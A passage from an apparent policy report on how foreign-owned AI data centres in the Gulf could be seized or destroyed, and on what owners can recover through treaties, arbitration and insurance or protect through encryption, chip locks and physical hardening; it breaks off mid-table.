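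About 200 aircraft remain in dispute. Russia's transport ministry has drafted a decree that would let airlines keep them until the end of 2028, and the owners do not expect to get them back, according to Estado de Minas' *O que impede a devolução de mais de 200 aviões arrendados* (2026).

### Control without ownership: Russia

Since April 2023, Putin has also placed foreign companies' Russian businesses under "temporary management". The foreign company still owns its shares on paper, but a state agency or state-chosen manager votes them and runs the business. Russia called this a response to Western measures against its own assets. Germany, for example, had taken control of the local subsidiary of the Russian energy company Gazprom a year earlier, and later nationalised it.

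Russia first took over power stations belonging to Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. In July 2023 it took over the Russian businesses of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg. Carlsberg had agreed to sell its Russian business only weeks before. That November, during a dispute over the company's brands, Russian police arrested two senior managers of Baltika, Carlsberg's Russian brewer.

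These takeovers have ended in different ways. Danone sold its business to a Russian buyer in 2024. That December, Carlsberg sold Baltika for about $320 million to a company owned by local managers. The Italian heating company Ariston got its Russian factory back in March 2025, after 11 months. Fortum wrote off €1.7 billion and began arbitration against Russia in 2024.

So temporary management can lead to either a cheap sale or the return of the business. An owner that doesn't know which to expect may accept a low offer, particularly if its employees are at risk of arrest.

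### Control without ownership: the Netherlands

Stable democracies also take control of foreign companies. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips used in cars, has been owned by the Chinese company Wingtech since 2018. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government cited national security and gave its economy minister the power to block decisions at the company. American officials had warned that Nexperia could face further export restrictions unless it replaced its Chinese chief executive, according to Jacobs in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*.

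A Dutch court separately suspended Nexperia's chief executive and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent control. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers including Honda had to halt some production. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that China lifted the ban after the American and Chinese presidents met, and that the Dutch government gave up its powers in November 2025 as a "show of goodwill".

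Jacobs described this as handing the company back, but the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026, the court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run. In August, Wingtech said it still had limited control over Nexperia's operations outside China and might bring a claim under an investment treaty, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese state media report.

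The dispute has since escalated. A Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) in assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). In November 2026, the Dutch court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. The officials the court put in charge are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

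The Dutch minister could withdraw his own order, but he could not tell an independent court to withdraw its measures. An owner relying on an agreement between two governments to recover a cluster could have the same problem. The rule of law would still help, because the owner could see the court's reasons and appeal.

### What carries over to AI chips

| Case | Trigger | Warning time | Who could run it afterwards | What the owner recovered |
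|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican oil, 1938 | Wage dispute | 17 days from the court ruling | Mexican workers | A small fraction of the claims |
| Iranian oil, 1951 | Demand for control of oil and its revenue | About six months before the last British staff left | Iranian staff, for the home market | 40% of a new consortium, plus payments |
| Venezuelan oil, 2007 | High oil prices and a demand for majority control | About two months | PDVSA, with the foreign partners that stayed | ConocoPhillips: less than a tenth by early 2026 |
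| Aircraft in Russia, 2022 | War, sanctions and owners' demands for their aircraft | 14 days | Russian airlines, with stripped and smuggled parts | AerCap: about 85% of insured value |
| Foreign firms in Russia, 2023 onwards | Western measures against Russian assets | Little or none | Existing staff under new managers | From almost nothing to the whole business |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Security concerns and American pressure | Little or none | European managers, cut off from the Chinese plant | The shares, but not control |

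The warning times suggest that an owner should plan for at most two weeks' warning. That is enough time to copy a cluster's data abroad, but not to move the cluster itself. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link can send in under half an hour. The owner would also have to delete the on-site copy, and might hesitate while it still hoped to keep the business running.

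An embargo on parts would probably work too slowly to protect the chips. After more than four years of sanctions, Russia's large airlines were still using about four-fifths of their aircraft, though that figure includes some Russian-made ones. Chips would lose most of their value in that time. Even if each of the 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run had permanently destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 17% of its chips in a year at that rate. The true rate would be much lower, because many of the interruptions had other causes.

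But an airline can keep flying with part of its fleet grounded, whereas a cluster short of parts would probably have to give up large training jobs. Russia's trouble with the A320neo also suggests that the newest equipment may be the hardest to maintain without its maker's help.

AerCap's high recovery rate is the part of the aircraft case least likely to apply to data centres. Russia had a reason to buy out owners because its airlines wanted to fly abroad, but a seized cluster never has to leave the country. A host government would have a reason to pay if it wanted more chips from the same suppliers. If it had already lost access to those suppliers, it would not have that reason, and the owner would have to seek compensation from its insurers or from the host's assets abroad.

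## What can an owner recover through treaties, courts and insurance?

International law allows a state to take foreign-owned property if it pays compensation. The owner of a seized cluster can therefore claim money from the host state, but has little hope of getting the machines back. If a third state destroys the cluster, the claim against the host is much weaker and the owner depends mostly on insurance.

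### What a government owes for taking property

Most investment treaties allow each government to expropriate the other country's investors only for a public purpose, without discrimination, through a proper legal process and with compensation. A taking that breaks any of these conditions is unlawful.

The usual standard is "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, a phrase the US secretary of state Cordell Hull used in 1938 after Mexico took American-owned farmland. Prompt means without undue delay. Adequate means the fair market value just before the taking, or before news of it drove the price down. Effective means paid in a currency the owner can exchange and take out of the country. In the 1960s and 1970s, many developing countries argued they owed only "appropriate" compensation, which might be much less. Many of them later accepted Hull's standard in treaties.

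The valuation date matters greatly for chips because they lose value quickly. If the imagined 1 GW site were seized when its equipment was a year old, the equipment would be worth about $32 billion. A tribunal ruling five years later would still start from that figure and add interest, even though the chips would be nearly worthless by then. In principle, the award would be enough for the owner to buy a new set.

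Most treaties also cover indirect expropriation, including "creeping" expropriation through a series of measures, but arbitrators usually require the owner to have lost control of the investment or nearly all of its value. Under newer American treaties, arbitrators weigh the measure's economic effect, the investor's reasonable expectations and the kind of measure it was. Ordinary safety or environmental rules rarely count as expropriation. Even a costly month-long power cut probably wouldn't. The owner might have a better chance of showing that the host had broken its promise of "fair and equitable treatment", a vaguer standard that covers arbitrary conduct.

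### When fighting destroys the site

Governments promise foreign investors "full protection and security" in almost every investment treaty, according to Al-Majed's *Protecting foreign investors amid missile attacks*. Arbitrators declined to read the phrase as a guarantee in *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd (AAPL) v Sri Lanka* (1990), the first treaty case decided at the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID.

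AAPL, a Hong Kong company, owned nearly half of a shrimp farm in Sri Lanka. In January 1987, fighting destroyed the farm during a government operation against Tamil rebels, and more than 20 of its staff died. AAPL claimed about $8 million, arguing that Sri Lanka was liable whether or not it was at fault. The tribunal held that a state owes only due diligence, meaning the precautions a reasonable government would take. Sri Lanka still lost, because it could have tried to remove suspected rebels from the workforce peacefully before sending in troops.

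AAPL won only $460,000 plus interest, less than 6% of its claim. The farm had barely begun exporting, so the tribunal awarded nothing for future profits. The owner of a new cluster could have the same problem, though signed customer contracts would help it prove its losses.

A state has less of an excuse when its own forces cause the damage. In 1997, a tribunal ordered Zaire to pay $9 million after its soldiers looted an American company's property. By contrast, Al-Majed argues that Saudi Arabia has met its duty by repeatedly intercepting missiles and reopening Riyadh's airport within ten days of a strike. If that is right, a Gulf government that competently defends a data centre but fails to save it owes the owner nothing for the failure.

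Many treaties add a clause on war losses. If the host compensates its own companies for war damage, it must treat the protected foreign investor at least as well. Stronger versions also require the host to pay when its forces requisition property or destroy it without military necessity, which would help an owner whose cluster the army took over in an emergency.

An attacker is legally responsible for damage from an unlawful strike, but collecting from an enemy state usually requires a political settlement. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council created a commission that paid victims $52.4 billion out of Iraqi oil revenue, with the last payment in 2022. The commission was set up after Iraq's defeat with the support of the council's permanent members. Neither condition is likely to apply to Iran soon.

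### Which treaty applies?

Among the Gulf monarchies, only Bahrain and Oman are publicly known to have treaties with the United States that let American investors bring claims directly. Bahrain's investment treaty took effect in 2001, and Oman's trade agreement, which has similar protections, took effect in 2009. An American owner therefore has no known direct treaty claim in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait, which include the two countries with the largest planned clusters.

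An owner whose home country has no investment treaty with the host state can often gain treaty protection by investing through a company in a third country that has one. Britain has a treaty with the UAE, for example, and Germany has one with Saudi Arabia. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips used Dutch companies to sue Venezuela, which has no investment treaty with the United States.

An owner that wants treaty protection by holding its data centre through a company in a third country has to set up that structure before a dispute is foreseeable. In 2015, arbitrators dismissed Philip Morris's claim against Australia over tobacco packaging because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary when the dispute was already foreseeable. Some treaties also let the host state deny protection to a shell company with no real business in the third country.

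An AI cluster's chips are harder to seize if an American parent company owns them directly. But a British holding company that owns only the local business may then have no claim under the treaty for the chips, which are the most valuable part of the site.

Without a treaty, the owner can ask its own government to take up the claim, but the government may decline for diplomatic reasons. The owner can also rely on its contracts. Hajjaji says that investors often choose arbitration in the Abu Dhabi Global Market or the Dubai International Financial Centre, financial zones with their own courts and English-style common law. He warns that local law may not fully recognise damages the parties fixed in advance. A contract with a state-backed landlord may not bind the ministry that issues a seizure decree, so the owner would want the state itself to sign or guarantee the contract.

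### From claim to payment

A treaty claim usually begins with a formal notice and several months of negotiation. If the negotiation fails, each side normally picks one arbitrator and a third presides. The case typically takes three to five years, and an attempt to annul the award can add about two more.

ICSID's member states must enforce the sums it awards as if they were final judgments of their own courts. Owners usually have to enforce other awards under the 1958 New York Convention, which the UAE and Saudi Arabia have both joined, but national courts can refuse enforcement on limited grounds. Courts in the country where the arbitration took place may also annul such an award. In 2013, a tribunal ordered Libya to pay a Kuwaiti company about $935 million over a cancelled tourism project, but a Cairo court later annulled the award.

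If the host won't pay, the owner has to find property to seize and then overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that protects a state and its property from other countries' courts. A state that agrees to arbitration usually gives up its own immunity in the case, but much of its property remains immune. In the United States, creditors can generally take only property that the foreign state uses for business there. They can't take embassies, military equipment or most central bank reserves.

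Gulf states hold much of their foreign wealth through sovereign funds, whose shares and buildings look like commercial property. But a fund is usually a separate legal person that doesn't owe the state's debts. An owner trying to collect from the fund would have to prove that the government controls it so completely that a court should treat the two as one. Creditors proved this about Venezuela's state oil company, and so reached its subsidiary Citgo. The owner would have less to prove if the state had waived immunity by contract for named assets as well as for lawsuits.

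### Who sells insurance, and what it covers

Legal claims are slow, so an owner that needs money within a year or two relies on insurance. Ordinary property, cyber and business-interruption policies usually exclude war. Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover* describes a luxury hotel in Dubai that caught fire early in the war with Iran. The hotel was insured against terrorism and sabotage but lacked the extra cover for war. Many other Gulf businesses had dropped war cover to save money.

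Owners can buy two main kinds of insurance. War and political violence insurance pays for physical damage from missiles, riots or rebellion. Political risk insurance is broader and can also cover acts by the host government. *Structured Credit and Political Risk Insurance Market Update* (2026), by the insurance broker Gallagher, lists risks including expropriation, forced sale, forced abandonment, selective discrimination, licence cancellation, and being unable to convert money or take it out of the country.

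The World Bank Group's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) and the US government's International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) also sell political risk insurance. The DFC covers political violence, expropriation and currency problems, according to Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026). A host state may hesitate to harm a project that either of them insures, since doing so would put it in dispute with a lender or an ally. The Gulf also has Dhaman, an insurer in Kuwait owned by 21 Arab states and four regional financial institutions.

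| Seller | Main cover | Approximate limit for one project |
|---|---|---|
| Private war insurers | Physical damage from war and unrest | $100 million for a Gulf data centre in April 2026, down from $3 billion before the war |
| Private political risk insurers | Acts of the host government, sometimes also war | Over $4 billion worldwide, if every insurer took part |
| DFC | Expropriation, political violence, currency problems | Traditionally $1 billion |
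| MIGA | Expropriation, war, currency problems, breach of contract | Traditionally $250 million of its own money, more with other insurers |

The limits overstate the cover a Gulf cluster could get. Gallagher's $4 billion figure adds up what insurers might offer anywhere in the world for contracts with governments, and the figure for other political risk cover is a little lower. DFC exists mainly to support investment in poorer countries, so a project in the UAE might not qualify. It announced a $20 billion insurance facility for the Gulf in March 2026, but only for ships.

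Policies against expropriation often have a waiting period of six months or more, in case the government returns the property, and many pay only book value, which falls quickly for chips. They commonly exclude losses caused by ordinary regulation and losses that the owner provoked by breaking local law. After paying, the insurer normally takes over the owner's claim against the host state.

Business-interruption insurance usually pays only if the site has suffered physical damage. Kayhan, a hardline Iranian newspaper, points out that an airport closed by a security threat may lose tens of millions of dollars without being able to claim. The owner of a cluster could be in the same position if its engineers left because of missile warnings.

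### What happened to prices in 2026

*PRI market pauses accepting new Gulf political violence risks* (Abbott, 2026) reports that political risk insurers had stopped accepting new political violence risks in key Gulf states by 4 March, within a week of the start of the war with Iran. When cover became available again, it cost far more. Joe Peiser of the broker Aon said that $100 million of cover had gone from $250,000 a year to $5 million, or 5% of the insured sum (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). Phillips-Robins and colleagues call this a nineteen-fold surge, though the new price is 20 times the old one. At the end of March, an analyst at the credit rating agency S&P put the price of cover for Gulf property even higher, at 6% to 8% of the property's value.

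Prices started to ease in June on hopes of peace, although Lockton's *How a Peace Agreement Could Impact Your Political Violence Insurance Costs* (2026) warned that insurers remained cautious about critical infrastructure. The attacks resumed in July. In September, the reinsurance broker Willis Re called political violence and terrorism "the standout hard market", meaning cover was scarce and expensive even as most other reinsurance became cheaper (Intelligent Insurer, *Specialty reinsurance bucks wider softening trend as losses drive divergence*). The French reinsurer SCOR said at its third-quarter results that war and political violence prices were still rising (Sabah, *Avrupa’da reasürans fiyatlarında çift haneli düşüş*).

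Aon's figures from April still seem to be the latest public prices for data centres. For airports, Kayhan quotes the broker Marsh as saying premiums had risen up to 100-fold since February. Kayhan also says that total political violence cover available in the Gulf fell from about $1 billion to $200 million. These numbers need some caution, because Kayhan has an interest in making the Gulf look unsafe and took the story from another Iranian outlet. But insurers still have reason to be wary, since a Houthi attack in November damaged a tower in Riyadh's financial district and buildings near it, according to Insurance Journal's *Houthi Attack Damaged Buildings in Riyadh Financial District* (2026).

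The price of cover against host governments rose much less. Insurance Business' *Geopolitics and digital infrastructure redraw global insurance risk map, WTW says* reported in May that the broker WTW expected political risk rates in Gulf countries to rise by up to 20% to 30%. This suggests that insurers feared Iranian missiles far more than Emirati or Saudi seizures. The evidence is useful because insurers lose money if they are wrong, but most had experience with hotels and pipelines rather than AI clusters.

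### Insuring a $50 billion site

Suppose the owner of the imagined 1 GW site, which cost $50 billion, wanted to insure it against war. Before March 2026, the owner could have bought $3 billion of cover, or 6% of the cost. In April, the owner could have bought $100 million, or 0.2%, which would have left $49.9 billion of a total loss uninsured.

If insurers had been willing to cover the whole $50 billion site at April's price of 5%, the premium would have been $2.5 billion a year, compared with $125 million at the old price. The higher premium would add nearly 30% to the $8.5 billion a year that such a site costs to own and run.

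But the insurers couldn't have offered that much. Howden Re's *Navigating a market in motion* estimates that insurers worldwide collect about $1.5 billion a year in premiums for political violence and terrorism cover. Losing one fully insured 1 GW site, which costs roughly $50 billion, would use up 33 years of those premiums. According to Peiser, global insurers had about $50 billion of war policies in force across the whole Middle East.

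Howden Re also found that many reinsurers were declining Middle Eastern risks with Western connections, which would include almost any American cluster. They preferred small policies on single locations. Splitting the 1 GW site into ten separately insured campuses might therefore increase the owner's cover, perhaps to $1 billion in total at April's limit, but that is still only 2%.

Most war damage in the Gulf seems to have been uninsured. Early estimates in Howden Re's report put insured losses at more than $3 billion. The insurer Allianz Trade later estimated physical damage at just over $200 billion, according to The New Arab's *Iran war cost Gulf $790 bn losses until 2030*. Even if insured losses turned out to be five times as high, they would be less than a tenth of the damage.

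Cover is easier to find outside the Middle East and North Africa. Wells (2026), in *Continued Middle East conflict drives ‘new equilibrium’ in terrorism and political violence*, reports WTW's estimate that insurers had about $3.5 billion of war capacity and $5 billion of terrorism capacity before the conflict, and that capacity had shrunk significantly only in that region. But even the full $5 billion is a tenth of the cost of the most expensive sites.

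A very rich company might insure itself, but one that borrows to build may have to buy cover to satisfy its lenders. Zurich, a large insurer, warned that many lenders want insurance for the full value of data-centre projects and that this creates a "significant stress point", according to Global Trade Review's *Risk, reframed* (2026). Coface and Allianz told the magazine that they had no immediate concerns about insurance capacity, but they were discussing data centres in general, most of which are far from any war.

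### What money cannot restore

Even an owner that recovered the full $50 billion would have to wait for new chips, transformers and buildings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening an American 100 MW data centre a year late costs about $550 million in value over its life. If the loss grew in proportion to size, it would be about $5.5 billion for a 1 GW site. They add that such delays compound, because a developer with less computing power builds weaker models, which attract fewer customers and give its researchers worse tools for building the next generation.

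Model weights are even harder to compensate for. If a government copies them, the owner keeps the original, so an insurance policy against physical damage or loss of property may pay nothing. An arbitration tribunal could award damages, but it would need to value the lost technical lead, and the model might be several generations old by the time the tribunal ruled. The government could also keep using the copy after paying the award.

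The home state may also suffer a loss that neither the owner nor its insurer has a right to claim for. If a rival gains the use of half a million chips, or learns how an American company built its best model, paying the company's shareholders does not reverse the rival's gain.

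## Can a cluster be made useless to whoever seizes it?

Compensation can't reverse such gains, so an owner has to prevent them in advance. It must make the model weights unreadable to whoever holds the building. The chips are harder to protect, because something inside the hardware has to stop them working for their new controller.

### Keeping the weights unreadable

Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can read them. If the owner encrypts every disk and keeps the key elsewhere, soldiers who carry off the disks can't read what is on them. They also have no practical way to guess the key if the encryption is modern and used properly.

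A model can't normally run on encrypted weights, so they have to be decrypted somewhere while the chips use them. In an ordinary server, an administrator with full control can copy them then. Confidential computing makes this harder. The processor decrypts the data only in a protected area and blocks the rest of the machine, including its administrator, from reading it. Nvidia offers this on its AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that governments could use confidential computing to test each other's models without seeing each other's secrets, but warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

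The decryption key can stay in another country until a machine needs it. When a server starts, the chip records what software it has loaded and signs the record with a private key stored in its hardware. Engineers call this remote attestation. A key server abroad checks the signature and compares the software with an approved list. If both checks pass, it sends the key in a form that only that chip can open. An owner who learns that police have entered the building can stop the key server from answering. Machines already running would keep their keys until they lost power, so the owner would also have to shut them down while it could still reach them.

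This makes the site dependent on its link to the key server, because some machines would need their keys again whenever they restarted after a fault. The owner can put key servers in several countries, and can split the key so that two of three custodians must agree to release it. Engineers at the site then never have the key, so they can't hand it over. They may still be in danger, because officials might not believe them or might use them as hostages to pressure the custodians.

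If a copy of the key has to be in the building, the site can erase it when sensors detect an intruder. This takes a fraction of a second however large the model is, whereas staff at the American embassy in Tehran were still shredding paper when the students broke in. If another copy is kept abroad, a false alarm only interrupts work until the site restarts, which costs about $1 million an hour if the whole of the imagined 1 GW site stops. The owner can therefore make the sensors fairly sensitive.

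### What the SL5 standard asks for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a facility that could protect weights from the most capable governments. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report. The standard is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that works with AI companies and security specialists.

The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It covers dishonest staff, tampered parts, break-ins, hacking, side-channel attacks and malicious data fed to the models. It is meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

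An SL5 network has no connection to outside networks, although encrypted links can join several SL5 sites. The weights stay in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building and runs only software that the owner has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing traffic slows any theft. At one megabit per second, for example, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about six months.

The most sensitive areas normally have no windows, and shielding blocks electrical emissions that could reveal secrets. Staff enter through two sets of doors that stop anyone from following them in, and two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. The chips must resist tampering, and their identity and software must be verified before they receive data.

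Chips now on sale fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and that manufacturers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. So confidential computing, as sold today, isn't designed to withstand an attacker who has physical control of the hardware. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that an older Nvidia chip passed a US government standard for cryptographic hardware at Level 2, which requires that tampering leave visible evidence. SL5 requires Level 3 for the devices that encrypt network traffic, which adds defences that detect and respond to tampering.

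SL5 would also protect a site better from foreign spies than from its own host. Guards may have to respond to an alarm within five minutes, which would help against a burglar but not against the host's army. The task force doubts that companies can vet staff well enough without government help, but in the Gulf the government best placed to vet local staff is also the one that might seize the site.

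Some of the rules would be awkward for an overseas cluster. The traffic limit that slows a thief would also stop the owner from copying its weights abroad in half an hour, as an ordinary fast link would allow, so the owner would have to store copies abroad beforehand. The isolated network suits training and internal use, but would not suit the half of the imagined site that answers customers' requests.

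The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and warns that they can't add the necessary features at short notice. An owner therefore has to decide whether to include them before it designs the building. US export law gives it less reason to do so than it might once have. According to Holland & Knight, the rule of November 2026 formally removed a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models.

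### Finding the chips

Location verification lets a chip's maker or a government check roughly where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. But Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location.

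IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Google reportedly already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

These location checks are meant to catch smugglers and do little against a government that seizes a cluster and runs it on site, because the chips are still at their approved address. If the government cuts the connection, the owner learns only that the chips have stopped responding. The checks would help more if someone removed the chips and connected them elsewhere.

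Seized chips would find buyers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that some smuggling had occurred (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). This trade suggests that today's chips run for unauthorised users.

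### Stopping the chips

Remote disabling means sending a chip an order to switch off. A disconnected chip would not receive the order and would keep running. Soldiers could cut the connection early in a seizure, as Myanmar's did when they cut data-centre cables on the first night of their coup.

Licences that expire avoid this problem. The chip works until a certain date, or for a certain number of operations, and then needs a new file signed by whoever controls the licences. The *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* proposes a version called offline licensing to enforce export controls. The chip can check the file without a live connection, so disconnecting it from the network doesn't keep it running after the licence expires.

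Suppose licences last 30 days and a government could get $4 billion of use a year from the seized site, as in the earlier example. It would get at most about $330 million before the chips stopped, compared with $20 billion over the remaining life of new chips without a lock. A shorter licence would leave it even less, but would make accidental shutdowns more likely. If the owner renewed a 30-day licence every week, the site could survive a five-day internet blackout like Kazakhstan's, but it could not do so with a one-day licence.

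All this assumes the lock holds. Whoever has the chips can hire specialists and keep trying to defeat it, even if that ruins some chips. Given enough time, a capable state has the advantage. But on the earlier figures, new chips lose 60% of their value in three years, so if the lock held that long, the government would still lose most of the value of what it had seized.

Stronger hardware could extend that time. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. A secure processor inside the enclosure controls what the chip does. In 2024 they thought one version could be ready in less than two years and fit existing chips. No large cluster is publicly known to use such an enclosure.

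### Harvesters and chipmaking machines

A remote lock reportedly kept Russian troops from starting harvesters they had stolen in Ukraine in 2022. CNN reported that May that the troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The account came from an unnamed Ukrainian businessman, who also said that the thieves had found specialists to try to get round the lock and could still sell the machines for parts. It isn't publicly known whether the specialists succeeded.

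The other precedent is a remote shutdown that nobody has publicly tested. In May 2024, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources as saying that the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, had assured the Dutch government that it could remotely disable those in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML's machines also need frequent maintenance and would probably not run for long without the company's help. AI chips need much less upkeep, so making a seized cluster useless would depend more on the lock.

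In both cases, the lock was meant to stop an invader. Taiwan has its own reasons to keep chipmaking machines out of China's hands, and a Gulf state might likewise welcome a lock that worked only against Iran. But the same lock on a Gulf cluster could also shut out the host government.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the bill would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that chipmakers could use inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips.

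The bill would not make chips stop working. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process and leaves more intrusive measures to a later study.

A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes it. The White House had not endorsed it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It was still pending on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that the head of an advocacy group saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the proposed chip measures would pass.

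The semiconductor industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet them but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which already covers more than 100,000 chips (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). That is about a fifth of the number at the imagined 1 GW site. The tool only reads data from the servers, so it can report a problem but not switch anything off (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for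 companies that refuse to install it (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before running. Reuters reported a similar plan from him in 2025.

| Measure | What it could deny the taker | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage, with keys elsewhere | Weights on disks | In ordinary commercial use |
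| Confidential computing and attestation | Weights in use, mainly against software attacks | On sale with recent Nvidia chips |
| SL5 facility | Weights, against state-backed intruders | Draft standard, and no AI site is publicly known to meet it |
| Enclosure that destroys the chip | Weights and chips | Research proposal |
| Location verification | Secret resale of chips | In partial use |
| Expiring licences | Use of chips | Proposed |
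| Remote disabling | Use of chips | Nvidia says its chips have no such feature |

### What an off switch would cost

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any, and the regulator is not known to have published technical evidence. Days later, Nvidia also rejected American calls for a disabling function. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

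This is a strong argument against a single switch for all chips. Anyone who stole its key could stop clusters in dozens of countries at once, which would make it a prime target for a state that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project. The danger would be smaller if each site had its own keys. The argument is also weaker against location checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that these need neither a back door nor a kill switch, and says that Nvidia's underlying worry is losing the trust of foreign customers.

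Host governments already fear losing their supply of new chips, and a lock under Washington's control would also let Washington disable the chips they already have, so some might choose Chinese chips instead. The owner couldn't avoid this by keeping the lock secret, because a lock deters seizure only if the host knows about it. The host could also still threaten to cut the power, which doesn't require working chips.

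Keeping the decryption keys for the model weights abroad should cause less friction with the host, because if the owner withdraws them, its own model stops but the host can still use the chips for other work.

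## Can data centres be defended against attack, or made less costly to lose?

Keeping decryption keys abroad can keep a model secret, but it doesn't protect the building from a missile. Ordinary security such as fences and guards doesn't necessarily help against air strikes either, according to Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data*. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that most of the industry's security standards are about limiting physical access.

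### Screens, nets and spare transformers

The cheapest measures protect the equipment outside the data halls. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, suggested to Stokel-Walker that owners build screens around generators and ventilation units, and hang nets or screens overhead to block the view from the air. A screen can stop fragments and a net may catch a small drone, but neither would reliably stop a Shahed drone, which carries about 50 kilograms of explosive. For that reason, Ukraine's grid company has built concrete shelters around many of its large transformers, though a heavy missile could still destroy them.

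*Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026) cites an investor's estimate in the newspaper Kommersant that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate network links add 5–10% to a data centre's cost. The estimate is for Russian sites, whose equipment is much cheaper than an AI cluster's, so it probably makes more sense to apply the percentage to the buildings alone. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) gives an average construction cost of $10.7 million per megawatt before chips, or $10.7 billion for the imagined 1 GW site. Hardening would then cost roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, about 1–2% of the site's $50 billion total cost.

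Spare transformers also look like good value. If transformers make up 5% of the site's cost, keeping a spare for every fifth one would cost about $500 million. The site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, so the spares would pay for themselves if they shortened one full shutdown by about three weeks, and they could save the owner years of waiting. The spares have to be compatible with the site's equipment and stored far enough away that the same attack doesn't destroy them.

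### Detecting and stopping drones

Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn of an approaching drone, giving staff time to take shelter. Stopping the drone is harder, and often illegal for a private company. Stokel-Walker notes that aviation law usually forbids jamming a drone's signals or shooting it down without official permission. In the United States, only certain federal agencies and, under a law passed in December 2025, trained state and local police may do either. According to Dnes.bg's summary of his article, the analyst Henry Rogers warns that American rules could make data centres much harder to defend. Abroad, the owner needs the host government's permission.

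Jamming also has technical limits. Some newer drones don't send or receive control signals. Others steer by satellite navigation, which a jammer can disrupt, but a drone that drifts 100 metres off course may still hit a campus several kilometres wide.

Companies have started to sell interception as a service. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) reports that a San Francisco start-up, Impact Drones, has announced autonomous interceptor drones for data centres, airports and power grids. The company would still need permission to use them.

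The approximate prices below show why cheap interceptors attract so much interest.

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
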